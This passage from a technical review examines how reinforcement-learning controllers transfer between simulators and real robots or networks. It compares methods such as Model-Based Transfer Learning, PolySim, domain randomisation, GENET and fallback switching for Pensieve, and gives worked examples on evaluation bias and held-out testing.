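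They also edited the starting images to look like places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. Scores in these scenes still correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, which they took as a sign that the method could test controllers for such places before anyone sends a robot. This seems to me the weakest part of their case, since no robot was tested in a real mine. If conditions in a mine changed which controller was best, an accurate simulator would show a lower correlation with the ordinary leaderboard. The high correlation could mean that the ranking holds in mines, or that the video model changed how the scene looks but still simulated it as if it were a kitchen.

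### When the controllers were trained in the simulator

Most of the controllers in these studies learned mainly from real data, so the correlations are largely evidence about the bottom row of the grid. They don't show that the simulator would correctly rank controllers from the top row, because only controllers trained in the simulator could have learned to exploit its errors.

Suppose a simulator gives three real-trained controllers scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and their real scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Each simulated score is 0.1 too low, so the correlation between simulated and real scores, r, is exactly 1. A fourth controller, trained in the simulator, has learned to exploit a fault in it and scores 0.95 in simulation but 0.2 in reality. Including this controller lowers r to −0.02, even though the simulator is unchanged and still ranks the first three correctly.

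In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested nine simulation-trained robot navigation controllers in a real laboratory and in a simulated copy of it. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, mainly because the simulator let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, and the controllers had learned to take short cuts this way. A real robot tends to get stuck when it hits a wall. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84.

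The same problem may appear in *PolaRiS*. About 1,000 steps of extra training on simulated demonstrations made the simulated scores better at predicting real ones, but training for much longer made them worse. Jain and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The first steps seem to get the controllers used to the simulator's images, and after that the controllers may start to learn things that are true only in the simulator.

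Testing simulation-trained and real-trained controllers in the same simulated column also favours the simulation-trained ones, because they are tested in the environment they were trained in. A correlation measured only on real-trained controllers can't correct for this bias. An engineer who wants to know which kind of training gives the better controller would have to test some controllers of each kind on the real robot, preferably including several that score close together in simulation.

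### Correlating two sets of home scores

A high correlation can also come from a comparison that involves no transfer. The robot benchmark H2RBench correlates the simulated scores of simulation-trained controllers with the real scores of real-trained ones. This compares the grid entries J(sim, sim) and J(real, real), so each controller is tested only in the environment it was trained in.

If three training methods have home scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 in simulation and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 in reality, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. None of these scores would change if every controller scored zero in the environment it wasn't trained in. The correlation is useful to someone who will collect real data anyway and wants to choose a training method cheaply in simulation. Someone who plans to train a controller in simulation and install it on a real robot needs J(sim, real), which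 the correlation doesn't include.

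## Using the grid to choose training and guard deployment

An engineer can respond to a failing cell, in either a simulator or a real-robot column, by changing the training or limiting when the controller is in charge. The engineer can train several controllers and use each where it works best, train one controller in several environments, or add practice where the controller does worse than a simple rule. The engineer can also leave the controller unchanged and switch to the simple rule when conditions look unfamiliar. Researchers have tested all four responses, though some of the largest published improvements are over weak alternatives.

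### A few controllers, each used where it works best

With a complete grid, this response needs no further training, because the engineer can simply pick the best row for each column. But a complete grid requires training in every environment. Model-Based Transfer Learning, the method that Cho and colleagues introduced, tries to find the useful rows without training the rest. It applies to environments that differ in one number x, such as a pole's length or the traffic flowing into a junction:

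1. Train a controller in one environment and test it in all of them, which fills one row.
2. Predict the home score for every environment that has no controller yet. A Gaussian process does this by fitting a smooth curve through the known home scores, with an uncertainty that grows away from them.
3. Predict the rest of each missing row by assuming that a controller trained at x loses θ|x − x′| when it moves to x′.
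4. For each candidate x, work out how far its predicted score in each x′ exceeds the best score so far in x′, count any shortfall as zero, and average over all x′.
5. Train where this average gain is largest, fill in that row and return to step 2.

Step 4 uses an optimistic home score, which is the prediction plus a multiple of its uncertainty, so that unexplored environments can still be chosen. The first few choices use a cruder rule, because a curve fitted to only one or two points predicts poorly.

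Cho and colleagues tested the method on ten traffic problems with 40 or 50 environments each, and on 12 simulated control problems with 100 each. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the averages are:

| Method | Controllers used | Traffic | Simulated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One controller per environment** | All | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| **One controller for all environments** | 1 | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| **Random choice of training environments** | 15 | 0.759 | 0.890 |
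| **Choice by distance alone** | 15 | 0.747 | 0.890 |
| **Model-Based Transfer Learning** | 15 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| **Oracle** | 15 | 0.785 | 0.930 |

The oracle chooses its 15 controllers one at a time using the complete grid, so its performance is roughly what an engineer who has already filled the grid could achieve.

Choosing training environments at random performs nearly as well as Model-Based Transfer Learning, which closes about 30% of the gap between random choice and the oracle in traffic and about a quarter in simulated control. With 15 controllers spread over 40 to 100 environments, most environments probably have a suitable controller nearby however the engineer chooses. The difference might be larger with three or four controllers.

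Most of the benefit comes from reusing good controllers. Fifteen randomly chosen controllers beat a full set of native ones because some native training runs went badly. In a task that involved advising drivers on acceleration at a motorway ramp, the random selection averaged 0.66 and the native controllers 0.43.

This also explains the largest published reduction in training samples. Cho and colleagues report that their method needs up to 43 times fewer samples to match the better of the first two methods in the table. That figure comes from the half cheetah, where neither of those methods averaged above 0.73 and random choice reached at least 0.91, so two or three controllers were enough to match them. The straight-line assumption in step 3 also fits this robot worst, with a correlation near zero between predicted and measured losses, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for most problems.

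### When the assumed loss has no direction

The assumption in step 3 also implies that the loss is the same in both directions, which is not always true in the measured grids. When the environments differed in traffic inflow, traffic-light controllers transferred worse from light traffic to heavy traffic than the other way, perhaps partly because heavy traffic is hard for any controller. A straight line also does not describe the results for speed limits, which made little difference in either direction, or for road lengths, which formed separate blocks within which controllers transferred well.

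An invented example shows how the direction of transfer can affect the choice of training junction. Five junctions have traffic levels 1 to 5, and the first controller is trained at level 3. The method predicts that every controller scores 0.90 at the junction where it was trained and loses 0.10 for each level it moves in either direction. The controllers actually lose 0.30 for each level they move up and 0.02 for each level they move down.

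| Controller | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From level 3, measured** | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| **From level 4, predicted** | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **From level 5, predicted** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **From level 4, actual** | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| **From level 5, actual** | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

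The predicted gain is 0.16 for both level 4 ((0.30 + 0.50) / 5) and level 5 ((0.20 + 0.60) / 5), so the method ranks them equally. In fact, adding the level 5 controller raises the average from 0.71 to 0.88, while adding the level 4 controller raises it only to 0.83. The first measured row already shows that performance drops more when a controller moves up levels than when it moves down, so the separate slopes suggested earlier would have favoured level 5.

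*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later variant, SD-MBTL, which detects the pattern of transfer and then picks a selection strategy to suit it. The paper's own method drops the distance assumption. It trains one controller on everything, makes several copies and fine-tunes each copy on a different group of environments. After a short warm-up, it fits a curve of the form L ± Be^(−dy) to each copy's score in each environment, where y is the amount of training so far. The curve can rise or fall, so extra training can help in one column of the grid and hurt in another. An optimiser then divides the remaining training among the copies to get as many environments as possible past a set pass mark, and the curves are refitted as new scores come in. Coverage was up to two or three times that of simple ways of dividing the training. The method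 has to test every copy in every environment repeatedly, so it only suits simulators that take little compute to run.

All these methods also require someone to know which environment the controller is in. A road's length is on the map and sensors can count cars, but friction inside a robot's joint is hard to measure. An engineer who can't tell the environments apart needs one controller that works in all of them.

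### One controller for several simulators

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained the Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate 14 recorded motions by running copies of it in up to three simulators at once (IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis). All the copies supplied experience for the same controller. A translation layer matched friction, motor settings and units across the simulators as closely as possible. MuJoCo was not used for training. An attempt counted as a success if the average error in body position never exceeded half a metre.

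| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IsaacGym** | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| **IsaacSim** | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| **Genesis** | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| **IsaacSim and Genesis** | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| **All three** | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

The headline gain of 52.8 percentage points in MuJoCo is over training in IsaacSim, the worst single simulator to train in. The gain over IsaacGym is 6.4 points. The published decimals are consistent with ten attempts at each of the 14 motions, which would give the 6.4-point gain a 95% interval of about −5 to +18 points, before allowing for differences between training runs.

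The choice of simulators seems to matter more than the number. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together gave no better results in MuJoCo than training in Genesis alone, and much worse results than training in IsaacGym alone. Genesis may still add something to the full mix, but the evidence is very limited because it comes from one motion, which Lei and colleagues tested separately. For that motion, training in IsaacSim and IsaacGym together gave a 10% success rate in MuJoCo, as did training in either one alone with randomised physical parameters. Training in all three simulators gave a 100% success rate.

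Training in all three simulators lowered success in IsaacGym from 100% to 92.9%, although it reduced the average position error there from 140 to 116 millimetres. Each training iteration took 5.0 seconds, compared with 2.1 in IsaacGym alone, because the faster simulators had to wait for Genesis. A useful comparison would be to spend the same time training two controllers in IsaacGym and keep the better one.

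Training in the simulators one after another worked less well. On five motions, it raised success in unseen simulators by 3.5% for IsaacSim and 4.9% for Genesis, but lowered it for IsaacGym and MuJoCo. Adding a third simulator to the sequence reduced success in simulators the controller had already trained in, by 10.7% in IsaacGym. This is catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what a network learned before.

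Lei and colleagues also ran controllers on a real G1 and report that every one worked without further training. These controllers had been trained in several simulators and with randomised physical parameters. The paper gives no trial counts and no real-robot results for controllers trained in a single simulator. The real column therefore shows that the approach can work, but we can't tell from it whether the extra simulators helped.

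Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. They prove that a mixture of simulators has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single simulator, but the proof assumes that reality is closer to the right blend than to any one simulator. If one simulator is already nearly right, mixing in worse ones could move training further from reality.

### How much variety to train on

Domain randomisation is an easier way to add variety. It randomly changes physical parameters such as mass and friction within one simulator. One option is to make the range wide enough to include every column that matters. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* tested this with three training methods (PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2) on 18 simulated tasks. Each method trained with no randomisation and then with four increasingly wide ranges. The narrowest varied a robot's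 mass from 85% to 115% of normal and the widest from 50% to 180%. The paper used two fixed test sets of 15 environments, one near normal conditions and one shifted away from them.

Randomisation often helped, but wider ranges did not reliably help more, even though the two widest included all the shifted test conditions. In a task where a finger spins an object, controllers trained on the narrowest range did well in the shifted conditions, none of which had come up in training. A wide range leaves less practice for each part of it and makes the task harder to learn. The transfer results come from the best training run in each setting, so they can't show how often wide randomisation makes training fail altogether.

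*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) proposed DORAEMON, a method that spreads the training conditions as widely as it can while the controller still succeeds in at least a chosen share α of episodes. It estimates success under a slightly wider range by reweighting episodes it already has, so it needs no extra tests. If success drops below α, it moves back towards conditions the controller can handle. A lower α allows a wider range and can produce a controller that works in more environments, so a high α isn't always best. A robot arm trained this way could push a real box whose weight, balance and friction were unknown in advance.

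### More practice where a simple rule does better

Neither approach considers whether a particular environment is worth more training. A low score may mean that the controller has more to learn, or that nothing can do well there. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GENET*, separate the two cases with a hand-written rule. They look for environments where the gap

J(rule, j) − J(learned, j)

is largest. If the rule does much better, a better way to act evidently exists and the learned controller has missed it. PAIRED, the maze-designing method described earlier, uses a second learned controller for the same purpose.

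Their method, Genet, first trains normally for ten iterations. It then searches the settings of the simulated network, such as link speed and buffer size, for the combination with the largest gap, estimating each gap from ten random environments. That combination then supplies 30% of training, and the earlier mix the rest. Genet repeats this nine times. Xia and colleagues report that the original range still makes up about 10% of training by the end, but nine successive cuts of 30% would leave only 4%. They saw little forgetting, and reserving a minimum share for the original range made results worse.

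An example from video streaming shows why the gap to the rule is more useful than the gap to a perfect controller. One set of network recordings, X, had small, rapid changes in speed, and another, Y, had larger but rarer ones. The learned controller was further from perfect on X, but training on X barely improved its performance there and worsened it on Y, whereas training on Y improved it on both.

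In new environments from the training range, Genet scored higher than ordinary training over the same wide range, by 8% to 25% in video streaming, 14% to 24% in congestion control and 15% in load balancing (choosing a server for each request). Genet's controllers also did better on recordings of real networks after training only on artificial ones. Xia and colleagues then ran the streaming and congestion controllers over five real internet paths, where they beat the alternatives in all but two cases. In one, the link was always fast enough for the highest video quality, so there was nothing to gain. In the other, the path had a longer queue than any in training, and the congestion controller did worse than the alternatives.

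The method depends on the rule performing reasonably well across the whole range of environments. Cubic slows down whenever packets are lost, even if the loss is random and the link has spare capacity. A learned controller can match Cubic there and still perform badly, so Genet would choose other environments for training. With a deliberately bad rule, such as sending requests to the busiest server, the search found nothing useful and Genet was left with ordinary training. Comparing the controller with several rules and using the largest gap would help.

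A large gap may also be impossible to close. Aurora, the congestion controller described earlier, has to collect several packet reports before each decision, while Cubic can react to every packet. More training therefore can't make Aurora respond as quickly as Cubic to a sudden loss of speed. The gap is also measured in raw reward, so environments with larger rewards can get too much training unless the scores are scaled first.

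### Switching to a simple rule

Training can't cover every condition, so some engineers leave the controller unchanged and watch for signs that it is facing conditions it can't handle. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the learned streaming controller Pensieve, with the buffer-based rule, BBA, as the fallback. Pensieve had already failed to beat BBA in the Puffer trial.

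The experiment used six sets of network speeds. Two were recorded on Norwegian 3G and Belgian 4G networks. The other four were drawn at random from two gamma distributions, a logistic and an exponential. One of the gammas is itself an exponential, with twice the average speed of the other exponential. The other gamma and the logistic have the same average but very different spreads. The sets therefore differ in both average speed and how much the speed fluctuates. Training Pensieve on each set and testing it on all six gives 36 cells, 30 of them off the diagonal.

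The score rewards high bitrate and penalises stalls and changes in bitrate. Rotman and colleagues scaled it as described earlier, with the buffer rule as the reference. Pensieve beat the buffer rule in all six home cells. In the 30 mismatched pairs, it usually did worse than the buffer rule and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random.

They compared three signals for deciding when to switch:

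- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A program learns which recent averages and fluctuations in network speed were normal in training. If the latest ones fall outside that region three times in a row, the buffer rule takes over.
- **Disagreement about actions.** Five copies of Pensieve train from different random starting weights. At each step the program drops the two that differ most from the average and measures how much the other three disagree. It switches if the disagreement varies too much over recent steps.
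- **Disagreement about future reward.** Five networks learn to predict how well a single Pensieve controller will do from the current situation. The program measures their disagreement in the same way.

Each signal needs a threshold. If the threshold is too sensitive, false alarms lose Pensieve's advantage at home, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the signal reacts too late elsewhere. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three gave the same home score. This score fell between those of the buffer rule and plain Pensieve, so the protection lowered Pensieve's performance at home.

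Over the mismatched pairs, all three methods improved on plain Pensieve's worst, average and median scores. Checking for unfamiliar inputs gave the highest worst-case and average scores, while checking for disagreement about future reward gave the highest best-case score. The input check switches away from Pensieve whenever network conditions seem unfamiliar, even if Pensieve would have performed well, so it is safer but misses some good results.

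Disagreement about actions did much worse. Its average was still below random choice, though its median was slightly the best of the three. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even in the training environment. Matching the original score there then required a high threshold, which missed real trouble. This is a problem for Amir and colleagues' assumption that good controllers behave alike. The input check was also by far the fastest to set up, taking under eight seconds to train, compared with about eight hours for each extra copy of Pensieve.

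These results cover one learned controller and one fallback in emulated networks, and Rotman and colleagues call them preliminary. A grid can help decide whether the approach suits another system, because the reference row shows where the fallback beats the learned controller. If the fallback doesn't do better in the columns that matter, switching to it won't help. The input check can't detect a change that leaves its inputs looking normal. It measured only network speed, so it would have missed a longer delay at the same speed.

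The earlier motor example shows how a late switch raises the cost. When the controller with gain 1.2 runs on its own motor, b = 1, the error is only ever 1 or 0. On the b = 2 motor, its first push takes the error to −1.2, a value that never occurred in training. If the compromise gain of 0.96 takes over at once, the total cost is 4.0. If the monitor waits for three unfamiliar states in a row, the cost rises to 10.7, and without a switch it would grow without limit. A real robot may have fallen over before the monitor switches, and stopping it halfway through a jump isn't a safe fallback either.

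### Best average or best worst case

The engineer still has to decide which row of the grid is best. In this invented example, a city wants one controller for a junction whose traffic may be light, normal or heavy. A fixed timetable scores 1 in every column and random signals score 0.

| Trained in | Light | Normal | Heavy | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light traffic** | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
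| **Normal traffic** | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| **Heavy traffic** | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| **All three** | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

The controller trained in normal traffic has the best average, and the one trained in all three conditions has the best worst case. The plain average weights the three conditions equally, but they are rarely equally common. If traffic is heavy for a share h of the time, and light and normal traffic split the rest equally, the controller trained in normal traffic averages 1.45 − 0.75h and the one trained in all three averages 1.175 − 0.075h. The broadly trained controller therefore has the better average only if traffic is heavy more than 41% of the time.

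At a junction with heavy traffic 5% of the time, the broadly trained controller averages 1.17 and the other averages 1.41. If a bad hour only means longer queues, the city should probably accept some bad hours for better performance the rest of the time. If heavy traffic blocks the route to a hospital, the average is the wrong measure. A practical compromise is to set a minimum score for each traffic condition and choose the controller with the best average among those that meet it. If the minimum is the timetable's score of 1, only the broadly trained controller qualifies.

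The other responses may avoid the choice. If sensors can measure the traffic, the city can use the heavy-traffic controller when needed and the normal-traffic one the rest of the time. This gives scores of 1.40, 1.50 and 1.40, which beat any individual row on both measures. Suppose instead that the city keeps the normal-traffic controller and switches to the timetable when traffic looks heavy. The detector gives false alarms 10% of the time and misses 20% of heavy periods. If scores mix in proportion to time, the row becomes 1.36, 1.45 and 0.94. Its average of 1.25 is better than any single controller's, but its heavy-traffic score is still slightly below the timetable's.

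The worst-case score comes from a single cell, so it is more sensitive than the average to noise and to the designer's choice of columns. If every controller scored near 0.1 at a flooded junction, small differences in that column would decide the ranking. Measuring each score's shortfall from the best in its column avoids this, because the shortfalls are small in a column where every controller fails. In the example, the largest shortfall is 0.35 for the broadly trained controller and 0.70 for the one trained in normal traffic.

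### Holding some columns back

Each of these decisions uses the grid's scores, and judging the result by those same scores makes it look better than it is, partly because of luck. Suppose 15 controllers all have a true score of 0.70 in some environment, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of the 15 scores will average about 0.79, but the winner will average 0.70 when the engineer tests it again. Cho and colleagues' published formula gives each environment the best score that any chosen controller achieved there, so their multi-controller results could include some of this bias, while the results for one controller per environment would not. Testing the chosen controller on fresh episodes would remove the bias.

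An independent test needs environments that played no part in any decision about training or deployment. New episodes in the same test environments aren't enough if the training has been adapted to those environments. If an engineer keeps adding practice until a controller works in ten test environments, the controller may have learned to handle those ten but little that would help in an eleventh. Similarly, a switching threshold tuned until it catches every failure in the grid may miss failures in other environments.

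The designer should therefore set some columns aside before training starts. Picking them at random often makes the test too easy. For example, a controller trained at link speeds of 48 and 52 megabits per second is almost guaranteed a good score at a held-back speed of 50. Holding back a whole block of speeds, and some beyond each end of the training range, makes the test harder. With recordings, it is better to hold back a whole network or city than random minutes from each.

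Lei and colleagues held back an entire simulator, MuJoCo, which is about as strict as a simulated test can be. But they used it to test controllers trained on several combinations of the other simulators, so an engineer who picks the combination with the best MuJoCo score would need a fifth simulator for an independent result. Xia and colleagues tested in new environments from the training range, then on recordings, and finally on real paths, moving further from the training conditions each time. Only the tests on real paths exposed the problem with long queues.

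When several controllers are in use, the engineer also needs a rule for assigning one to a new environment without looking at its scores there. One such rule is to use the controller from the most similar training environment. For a small grid, the engineer can leave out one environment at a time, removing both its row and its column, make all the decisions from the remaining data, and then test in the omitted environment. If the only decision is which controller to assign, this test can reuse the existing controllers. Controllers trained on several environments have to be retrained each time without the omitted one.

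Testing on a few held-back columns can reveal a failure but can't rule out many others. If an engineer tests a controller in three environments drawn at random from those it will meet, and it passes in all three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. After 20 passes out of 20, the upper limit is 14%. If a failure in a held-back column leads the engineer to change the training, that column has become part of the selection process, so the next version has to be tested on a new one.
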